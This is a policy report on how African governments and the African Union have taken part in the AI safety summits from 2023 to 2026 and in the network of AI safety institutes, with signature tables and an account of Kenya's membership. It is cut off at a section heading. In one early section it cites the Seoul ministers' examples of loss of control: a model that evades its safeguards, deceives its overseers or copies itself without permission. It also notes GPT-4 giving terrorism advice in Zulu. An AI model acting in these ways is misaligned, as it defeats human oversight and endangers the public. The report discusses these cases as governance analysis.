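# African participation in the AI safety summits and the network of AI safety institutes

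## The summits, the network of safety institutes and the African Union

The AI safety summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the most capable AI systems. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. The Seoul meeting led to a network of public bodies that test advanced AI systems, and its members are nine countries and the European Union. African governments have taken part in all four summits, and one of them, Kenya, belongs to the network. The African Union, to which every African state belongs, has been much less involved in both.

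### Frontier AI, frontier risk and AI safety

The British hosts focused the first summit narrowly on frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a letter and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow system does one job. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model when delegates met at Bletchley Park, but it has long since ceased to be one because the threshold rises as the technology improves. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to this shifting threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted him calling "frontier model" an "undefinable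 moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation.

Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause. The British introduction named two kinds, misuse and loss of control. The ministers who met in Seoul gave examples of both in a statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Their example of misuse is a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. For loss of control, they described a model that gets round its safeguards, deceives the people overseeing it or copies itself without permission.

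The British introduction acknowledged that AI safety has no agreed definition and used the term broadly, to mean preventing and reducing harms from AI of any kind, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether to one person or the whole world. This includes harms from misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. The British government called these risks serious but left them to existing international processes and national policy so that the summit could focus on frontier risk. A government can therefore care a great deal about AI safety and still have little to say about frontier risk, the subject of the first summit. When Kenya announced a leading role in African AI safety in September 2026, for instance, the emphasis was on protecting children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

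Some cases fall under both headings. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) cites evidence that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when users wrote to it in Zulu. This is misuse of what was then a frontier model, but the weakness came from poor coverage of an African language, which most people would classify as a problem of inclusion or bias.

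### How the theme of the summits changed

The hosts of the Bletchley Park summit limited it to about 100 participants, and the governments there agreed a declaration that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. The ministers kept the passages on weapons and human oversight, and added others on industrial growth and on helping developing countries to build and use AI. France then renamed the event the AI Action Summit. "Action" meant chiefly adoption and investment, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, explained in *France's AI Action Summit*. More than 1,000 people came, from over 100 countries. The Paris statement, in the copy that the policy site Digital Watch published as *AI Action Summit* (2025), has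 a paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that praises the two earlier summits, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have vanished from the official documents. But the only risk the statement promises in that paragraph to keep addressing is the risk to the integrity of information, and the statement mentions neither weapons nor loss of control.

India chose "impact" as its theme. The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI resources (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). One pillar concerns secure and trusted AI, but the declaration does not contain the word "safety". Fortune (2026) judged the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments. The Swiss government has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the motto for the Geneva summit (La Télé, *Sommet sur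 l'IA 2027 à Genève*, 2026).

None of the summits' closing documents is binding, and what governments endorse by signing has changed from one summit to the next. Governments that signed at Bletchley Park accepted a description of frontier risk and an agenda for studying it. Those that signed in New Delhi endorsed a programme for spreading the benefits of AI, which requires much less of a country with no AI laboratories and offers it somewhat more. The increase in African signatures between the two summits is therefore weak evidence of growing African interest in frontier risk.

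### What a safety institute does, and what the network is for

A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks for a government. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all governmental and technical, had a clear remit for the safety of advanced systems, and had no power to regulate. An institute of this type can report that a model is dangerous but cannot take it off the market. The European Union's AI Office differs because it does regulate, and Singapore differs because it gave the job to an existing research centre.

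The central activity is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can or will do. Evaluators first decide what claim the test should inform, for example whether a model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and choose tasks that bear on it. They then decide whether to measure the model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and adjust their instructions and settings to match. Drawing out the best performance is called elicitation. Afterwards they read transcripts to check that nothing went wrong in the test itself, and report the result with its uncertainty. These steps follow *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, in which the British institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) set out the points network members had agreed on by early 2026. Members also agreed that evaluations should cover different languages and cultures,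 since safeguards that work in one language may fail in another.

The main reason for a network of safety institutes is to make their test results comparable, which they would not be if every institute tested in its own way. Leaders in Seoul signed a Statement of Intent to build one, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set themselves four tasks: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common practice in testing (including joint exercises), shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". The statement refers throughout to institutes and "government mandated offices", which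 allows for a member with no institute of its own.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. The network has no power over AI companies and little over its own members. Members get access to methods and colleagues, and can help write the guidance.

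### The African Union, its Commission and Smart Africa

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states: the 54 African members of the United Nations and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara. Heads of state and government take its main decisions in an Assembly. The AU Commission, in Addis Ababa, is the executive body. The member states elect its chairperson, deputy chairperson and six commissioners, and its permanent staff prepares decisions, carries them out and deals with outside partners. An invitation to "the African Union" would usually go to the Commission. Whether the Commission could then commit member states depends on its mandate, the authority they have given it to take a position in their name. The AU adopted a common text on AI, the Continental AI Strategy, in 2024.

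Smart Africa is easy to confuse with the AU but is a separate alliance of governments on digital policy, with companies and other bodies as partners. Seven countries (Burkina Faso, Gabon, Kenya, Mali, Rwanda, South Sudan and Uganda) adopted its founding manifesto at a summit in Kigali in 2013, and it had 40 member countries by May 2025, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. Smart Africa also initiated the Africa AI Council, which is meant to coordinate AI strategies across the continent and was endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Wiaterek and colleagues expected the council to concentrate on building an AI industry and to avoid heavy regulation. A summit host who wants African representation can therefore approach at least two continental organisations as well as 54 national governments, and no rule sets which to approach first.

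### Six forms of taking part

"Africa was at the table" and "Africa was excluded" can both be true of the same meeting, because people use "taking part" to mean at least six different things.

| Form | Test |
|---|---|
| Being invited | Did the host ask this government or organisation to come? |
| Attending | Did a delegate take part in the meeting on its behalf? |
| Signing | Does its name appear among those agreeing to the closing document? |
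| Being a member | Is it on the network's own list of members? |
| Contributing work | Did its people run tests, write guidance or supply data for a shared product? |
| Representing others | Have other states given it a mandate to speak for them? |

There is little public record of which governments were invited to the summits. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees at Bletchley Park, but it does not show whether an absent government declined or was never invited. Attendance is easier to establish, but not every government that attended a summit signed its declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom both went to Paris and refused to sign. New Zealand is on the Bletchley Park list but joined the declaration only on 23 October 2024, almost a year later, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety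 Summit* (2023).

Ministers from 27 countries agreed to the Seoul statement, but the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) omits eight of them, including Kenya and Nigeria. The most likely explanation is that the list is incomplete, since the ministers based their statement on the discussion at their own session. Rwanda is the only African country on the list, so the list alone probably understates African attendance.

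Signing and membership come apart in both directions. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, the network's founding document, and for a time looked like potential members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) does not count them among the initial ten. Kenya did not sign that statement and is a member. (Germany and Italy do have an indirect seat through the European Union, which no African country has through the AU.)

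Membership does not guarantee a share in the work either. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) credited new papers on open problems in testing to the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes. The other members had no papers on that list. Kenya has contributed elsewhere. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names it among the participants in a joint exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

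Representing others is the hardest test to pass, and it causes most of the confusion about Africa. Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in May 2025 of "Africa's exclusion" from discussions at the network, six months after Kenya had helped to launch it. This is wrong as a statement about membership but makes better sense as one about representation, because a Kenyan official in the network represents Kenya rather than the continent, even though the other 53 African countries have no seat. Europe's arrangement is different. Digital Watch's copy of the Paris statement lists the European Commission with the words "and the 27 member states", but lists the AU Commission alone.

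African states therefore meet the easier tests of participation. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the Bletchley Park summit, and many more governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, though the AU did not. But African states have mostly taken part individually. This was true even of the initiative for African AI safety that Kenya announced in September 2026. Capital FM named Australia and the United Kingdom among the countries working with Kenya on a declaration, but named no other African government. Why do African states so rarely act together at these meetings, even as more of them take part?

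## Attending and signing: African governments at the summits, 2023 to 2026

Fifteen of Africa's 54 states have signed the closing document of at least one of the four summits. Kenya and Rwanda signed at all four, Nigeria at three, and Morocco and Senegal at two. The other ten signed once. In November 2026 Sierra Leone, which had signed none of the four, endorsed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a text on frontier risk that President Emmanuel Macron of France launched outside the summit series.

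The table counts only states, not the European Union or other organisations. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers agreed separate documents there on successive days.

| Meeting | States that signed | African states that signed | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 11% |
| Seoul, leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 | None | 0% |
| Seoul, ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 11% |
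| Paris, February 2025 | 57 | 7: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | 12% |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | 13% |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | 1: Sierra Leone | 11% |

### The same three governments at Bletchley Park and Seoul

Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to plan the Bletchley Park summit, said it was limited to about 100 participants because the venue is small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* quoted him on the "very tough decisions about invitations" that followed. The places would go to cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. Companies had to be "building the most powerful models" to qualify, but UKTN reported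 no comparable rule for governments.

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees had about 120 names: 27 guest governments, seven multilateral organisations, and more than 80 companies, universities and other bodies. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African governments among the 27. In its press release on the declaration, the UK government (2023) described the countries it had convened as "Leading AI nations". Leadership in AI cannot have been the only criterion, since these three countries and the Philippines had no companies building frontier models. The hosts evidently also wanted some geographical spread, and they mentioned Africa by name when announcing how widely the declaration had been supported.

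Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda all ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI, according to *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’*, a report by the African technology news site Condia. Rwanda had one of the continent's few national AI policies and had earmarked about $76.5 million for its first five years. Nigeria had started a grant scheme for 45 start-ups and researchers the month before the summit. Kenya had no AI strategy yet. Readiness may have guided the hosts' choice, but it doesn't explain why the other seven governments in the top ten were absent. South Africa was the most conspicuous absentee. Of the 19 countries in the G20, the forum of large economies, only South Africa, Argentina, Mexico and Russia were not at Bletchley Park.

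Bosun Tijani, the minister for the digital economy, represented Nigeria, and Paula Ingabire, the minister of ICT and innovation, represented Rwanda. Condia did not name a minister for Kenya. Tijani's speech differed in emphasis from the hosts' agenda. He first described AI as a historic chance to give people everywhere access to "insights and intelligence", then discussed the need for safe, ethical and inclusive development.

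The African Union was not among the seven multilateral organisations, which were the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations. The organisers did list one AU organ, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, under academia and civil society. The commission monitors how states observe the continent's human rights charter and has no authority to negotiate for the AU's member states. Its position on the list suggests that the organisers wanted its expertise.

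The three African governments that attended the Bletchley Park summit all signed its declaration. The lists of attending and signing governments were nearly identical, except that New Zealand signed late and Chile signed but is not on the attendance list.

The leaders' session in Seoul was much smaller. Ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, and none of the ten was in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. In the text republished by the Australian government, the leaders recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI" and promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in the conversation. They annexed the Statement of Intent on a network of safety institutes to the declaration, so no African government signed the statement either.

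The countries that signed at the ministers' meeting the next day were almost the same as those that had signed at Bletchley Park. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed again, Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time, and Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign. Chinese officials still took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which also lists the signatories. Governments could evidently come to Seoul without signing, but the three African governments known to have been involved all signed.

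### More signatories in Paris and New Delhi

France abandoned the small format. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French president's office issued on the second day, counts companies and researchers among the participants from more than 100 countries, so the number of African governments that sent a delegation cannot be determined from that figure.

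The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported the usual total of 58 signatory countries, but the Élysée's numbered list of 58 includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57. Seven of these are African. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa joined the three that had signed before, and the AU Commission signed separately. Seven is a minimum, because the list shows who had signed on the day and governments can join such statements later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

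African governments were more prominent in one of the summit's projects than in the list of signatories. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were three of the nine countries that founded a platform for public-interest AI, which is meant to support shared data, models, computing power and training. The statement acknowledged the AU's Continental AI Strategy alongside the work of the OECD and the G7, and named a coming summit in Kigali among the next milestones. It had more African content than any of the earlier documents.

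Twelve African countries signed in New Delhi, up from seven in Paris. Of the Paris signatories, only Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and Senegal signed again; Djibouti, Nigeria and South Africa did not. Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania were new.

The absence of Nigeria and South Africa is hard to explain. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) listed the endorsers without comment, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa is known to have given a reason. They probably did not object to the content. Nigeria had signed two documents with far more about frontier risk, and both countries had signed the Paris statement, which had roughly the same priorities as New Delhi's. The Indian hosts are also unlikely to have overlooked them, because India had co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier.

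A missed deadline would be a more ordinary explanation, but the timetable gives it only modest support. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than expected, with 88 endorsers. The ministry's list now has 92, counting the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so endorsers could still be added after publication. Unless one of the two governments explains its absence, the absences should not be read as a judgement on the summits.

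### African shares of the signatures

The number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley Park in 2023 to twelve in New Delhi in 2026. Their share of all signatory states rose only slightly, from 10.7 per cent (3 of 28) to 13.3 per cent (12 of 90), because the number of other signatories grew almost as fast. African states make up 28 per cent of United Nations members (54 of 193), so a proportionate share in New Delhi would have been about 25 signatures.

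The gap looks different when measured by the share of states that signed. At Bletchley Park, about 6 per cent of African states signed (3 of 54), compared with 18 per cent of the UN's other members (25 of 139). In New Delhi, the figures were 22 per cent (12 of 54) and 56 per cent (78 of 139). African states went from being about a third as likely to sign as other states to about two-fifths as likely. This improvement is small and rests on few signatures. If nine African states had signed in New Delhi instead of twelve, there would have been no improvement.

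More African governments have signed over time, but few have done so consistently. Ten of the fifteen African signatories have signed only once, which shows only that they were willing to support one document at the time. Kenya and Rwanda are the only two with an unbroken record. African participation across the whole series has mostly meant these two, along with Nigeria up to 2025.

### What the signatories agreed to

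Signing has never required much of an African government, though the reasons have changed. The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, placed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI. It encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and loss of control. Most of these developers were American companies, so Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were endorsing responsibilities for firms outside their borders.

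The Seoul ministers went further and wrote the most detailed account of frontier risk in the four summits' documents. Five of the six paragraphs in their section on safety mention frontier AI. Besides describing the risks themselves, they took on several tasks, and how far these apply to an African signatory depends on the wording:

- The ministers recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their jurisdictions. This applies to Kenya as much as to the United States, since Kenyans can use the same chatbots.
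- They recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks. This covers no model in Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda.
- They planned to identify thresholds, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.
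- They planned to share good practice and test data through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and noted that tests must take account of different languages and cultures.

A Rwandan minister agreed in Seoul that governments should work out how much risk from a frontier model is too much. This is the clearest commitment on frontier risk that any African government made at the four summits. The statement's preamble acknowledges "our different domestic capacities", so nobody expected Rwanda to do what the United Kingdom would do.

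The Paris statement sets no thresholds and does not contain the word "frontier". Its signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments companies made at the first two summits. Their stated priorities were wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The practical projects concerned energy, jobs and the public-interest platform.

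The commitments weakened further at New Delhi. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier" or "risk". Its signatories mostly "recognize" or "take note of" projects that others may join. Some of these could be useful to a government that cannot test AI itself. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country may adapt. A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI promotes access to basic resources. The section on security states only that it is important to understand "potential security aspects" better.

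Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates in New Delhi were still discussing child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Companies at the summit separately promised to test their models better in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. The promise concerns a weakness that matters in Africa, but it places no obligation on any government.

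### The Paris Call of November 2026

Frontier risk was again the main subject at a meeting outside the summit series that produced the Paris Call. Macron held the meeting, a working session on AI security, by video conference on 9 November 2026 with about fifty participants, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported three days earlier that he was inviting practitioners, researchers and industry figures.

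Two official lists of signatories differ on whether any African state signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed those six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The later list should be preferred because, according to the Canadian page, the statement was still open to new endorsements and being updated. Early press accounts of six signatories, none of them African, were therefore soon out of date.

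President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone probably took part, in person or at least by video. His office published a report, *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*, whose full headline mentions "Frontier AI Security" and his demand for a greater African voice in global governance. Its subject and timing fit Macron's session. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African signatories of the earlier texts on frontier risk, are on neither list.

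The text is closer to what was agreed in Seoul than to what was agreed in New Delhi. In the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They recognise that the network of safety institutes can make test methods and results more accessible "to countries across different regions". Of the network's ten members, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are on the Dutch list, but Kenya is not.

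Governments also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their own evaluations in a standard format, to share timely information about serious incidents, and to offer whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns. A country that runs no evaluations can still do the last two. Policymakers also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This may matter more to Sierra Leone than the testing provisions, because it imports its AI.

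The commitments remain voluntary. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the text as lacking enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

### Did more governments sign because the documents changed?

The number of African signatures rose as frontier risk disappeared from the documents, but there are good reasons to doubt that the subject had kept African governments away.

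Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the African governments that had the chance to sign, signed the Bletchley Declaration and then the more detailed Seoul statement. Three governments are a small sample, and the British hosts may have picked the ones most likely to be interested. But no African government is known to have attended one of the first two summits and refused to sign, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom both refused in Paris, where the text contained little on frontier risk.

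The growth in other regions also suggests that the early focus was not a particular obstacle for African states. If it had been, African signatures should have risen much faster than others when the focus changed. Between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, African signatures rose fourfold, while signatures from the rest of the world rose threefold, from 25 to 78. The same factors probably brought in new signatories both in Africa, such as Botswana and Tanzania, and elsewhere, such as Bolivia and Uzbekistan.

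The summits alone cannot separate the effect of the change of subject from that of the change of format, because the documents lost their frontier content at the same summit where the hosts admitted a thousand people. A partial comparison comes from November 2026, when Paris produced two declarations on AI safety within two days. Nine states joined the Paris Call. The other declaration concerned the protection of children, and The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that dozens of countries signed it. The host and the city were the same, but the Paris Call, which was narrower and more technical, attracted far fewer governments.

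This suggests that content affects how many states sign, though the comparison is imperfect because the guest lists differed and the Paris Call was open to further names. The comparison also does not show that the effect is stronger in Africa. One of the nine states on the Paris Call is African, which is 11 per cent, the same share as at Bletchley Park. With only nine signatories, however, that share depends on a single government. A change in subject may help to explain why there were 90 signatories in New Delhi and 28 at Bletchley Park, but it does little to explain why Africa's share was so low at both.

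### Did the hosts simply not ask?

A simpler explanation, and a very plausible one for Bletchley Park, is that most African governments were never invited. The hosts had room for only 27 guest governments, so they had to leave out more than four-fifths of the world's governments, and Clifford said openly that they were making hard choices. Some absent governments may have declined, but it would be surprising if dozens of African ones had turned down such scarce places, and none is known to have complained of a scheduling conflict.

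Lack of space explains why the list was short, but not who was on it. The hosts included 24 governments from outside Africa, or 17 per cent of all non-African governments, and 6 per cent of African ones. The difference must come from how they chose. A preference for countries with strong AI industries, large economies or close ties to Britain would produce such a result without any intention to exclude Africa. The same preference would explain why the OECD attended and the AU did not, though here too an invitation may have been declined without any record of it.

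The leaders' session in Seoul is a clearer case, because the venue cannot have limited who attended. Chambers had reported from the first summit that South Korea would co-host a virtual one within six months, and the leaders did meet online. President William Ruto of Kenya could have joined a video call as easily as the prime minister of Singapore. The hosts wanted a small group and chose one with no African member. The next day, three African ministers agreed to the longer statement.

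Missing invitations explain less from 2025 onward. Paris had participants from more than 100 countries, and 90 states endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including Bhutan, Fiji and Suriname, so India was not reserving it for AI powers. India may still have sent African governments fewer or later invitations than it sent others, and nobody outside the Indian government can rule this out without the invitation list. But the 42 African states that did not sign in New Delhi include Nigeria and South Africa, which a year earlier had signed the statement of the Paris summit that India co-chaired. Missing invitations could explain all 42 cases only if India did not invite those two countries, which seems unlikely.

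Chile's signature at Bletchley Park suggests that a government could also sign without being an ordinary participant. States have also been able to sign late, and the Paris Call gained three within about a day. No African government is known to have asked to join the Bletchley Declaration late. A ministry that did not attend may not know that it can ask, so the hosts' original choice of whom to invite probably had a lasting effect. But the documents were public after the first summit, and a government that wanted to be associated with them could have written to the British government.

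Sierra Leone's signature shows how much an opportunity to sign can matter. The country had no previous record in the summit series, and the text it signed was more demanding than the one that 42 African states did not sign in February. Bio's call for a greater African voice also confirms that at least one signatory considers the present arrangement too narrow. But Sierra Leone is only one government, and its presence beside Macron does not indicate how many others he approached.

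Invitations alone do not explain why African governments did not act jointly. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the same two documents on frontier risk within seven months, each time in a group of fewer than thirty states, where three governments with a common position would have had some influence. Each signed in its own name, and neither list of signatories includes an African grouping. Exclusion from one meeting also did not prevent later participation. Kenya had no part in the leaders' session that planned the network of safety institutes, but it was a member of the network by November 2024.

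## Membership: how Kenya joined the network without a safety institute

Kenya joined the network in the six months between the Seoul summit and the first meeting of members in San Francisco, although it had no safety institute and had not signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. It had a technology envoy who could attend, and a recent agreement on AI with the American government, which organised the meeting.

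### From Seoul to San Francisco

The leaders who signed the statement on 21 May 2024 agreed to very little. In the text published by the UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They praised the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes", and listed things these bodies might do together, such as exchanging evaluations, monitoring incidents and sharing information about the risks of particular models. They did not say who the key partners were, how another country could become one, or what it would need to have at home.

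Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network's launch at the same summit. On 18 September she and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, announced that their departments would host its first meeting. CSIS wrote that this announcement confirmed Kenya as the last of the ten initial members "instead" of Germany and Italy. The meeting opened on 20 November with the US AI Safety Institute as the network's first chair.

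| | Signed the Seoul statement | Member at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | Only through the European Union |
| Kenya | No | Yes |

EU membership cannot fully explain why Germany and Italy have no seats of their own, because France is also in the EU and has one. France may have had more to contribute. In May 2024, according to CSIS, two French public research bodies announced a joint programme to evaluate general-purpose AI models.

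### The wording that admitted Kenya

Under the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), "government mandated offices" need only "facilitate AI safety and evaluation", so an office does not have to evaluate anything itself. A ministry that found Swahili speakers to help with another country's test would arguably be facilitating evaluation.

The American hosts had used narrower wording two months earlier. According to *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), a notice from NIST, the standards agency that housed the American institute, each member would send technical experts from its institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". The description in the mission statement omits the word "scientific". An envoy's office fits the later wording much better, but we can only guess whether the drafters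 changed it for Kenya, because Australia also had no institute at the time and the EU's AI Office is partly a regulator.

The members did not use the looser wording throughout the document. Two sentences later they call their institutes and offices "technical organisations", which poorly describes a diplomatic office. Some readers will also have thought Kenya had an institute, since TIME listed it among the countries whose AI safety institutes made up the network.

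Kenya did not have to meet any published entry requirement. Just before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. They thought it was better understood as a gathering of different organisations than as a single organisation. At that stage, the members were those who came and agreed to the mission statement, and the hosts had a good deal of influence over who they were.

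### Why Kenya?

Neither government explained why Kenya in particular became a member. The American fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, lists Kenya among the initial members without comment. It gives reasons for having a network, including the wish to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Raimondo had spoken in September of working with "allies and like-minded partners", and the members made inclusion one of their four tasks. An African member made that promise more credible, but a Latin American member would have done so too, and the network had none.

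Kenya's stated reasons were almost the same as the American ones. Philip Thigo, the country's Special Envoy on Technology, said the network would share knowledge and "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to the public broadcaster KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. In the plenary session he spoke of making the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. These are sensible reasons to want a network, but they don't explain why Kenya joined rather than, say, Ghana or Peru.

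A bilateral agreement with the United States is a better clue to how Kenya joined. Raimondo and Eliud Owalo, the Kenyan minister for the digital economy, announced a partnership on AI, data and skills on 24 April 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*). Much of it concerned trade. In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, the two ministries looked forward to American investment in Kenyan data centres and to privacy rules that would let data flow between the countries. They also undertook to identify areas of cooperation on AI, "including potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

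Four weeks later Raimondo launched the network in Seoul, and in September she announced its first meeting. The connection is circumstantial, but it explains the choice of Kenya better than anything else in the public record. Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the same two summit documents as Kenya, and both had ministries that could have qualified as "government mandated offices". Something else must have set Kenya apart, most likely its working relationship with the United States, which hosted the meeting.

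Washington may have meant Kenya's seat in the network as the start of something larger, but it was slow to follow up. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, wrote in June 2026 that a structured AI partnership between the United States and Africa had "yet to emerge". In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026), she proposed starting one with Kenya.

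### The office behind the seat

President Ruto appointed Thigo as envoy in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* describes the post as the first of its kind in Africa. Thigo had worked in technology policy and was already a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The UN Economic and Social Council's biography, *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025), places him in the Office of the President. Opoku writes that the envoy's office also belongs to the State Department for Foreign Affairs, and calls it Kenya's "diplomatic mission for emerging technologies".

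The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) supports that description. It reports that Thigo and his staff met Danish, Finnish, French and Italian officials that month, as well as Uber's head for East Africa and a company planning to install 3,000 advanced AI chips in Kenya. They also briefed armed forces leaders on AI and helped promote a food trade fair.

Some of the month's work was closer to safety. A team called the Action Lab held working sessions on a national AI policy and discussed a planned AI Safety Prize Challenge with the Centre of AI Security and Access, which might help with the safety frameworks and judging criteria. With the Emerging Technologies Institute, it also chose 17 AI projects from a list of 40 based on their public value, readiness and potential to grow. The institute was deciding which systems Kenya should deploy rather than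 testing whether frontier models are dangerous. However, "trust and safety" was one of the fields the 17 projects covered, so the two jobs could eventually overlap.

### What Kenya has built at home

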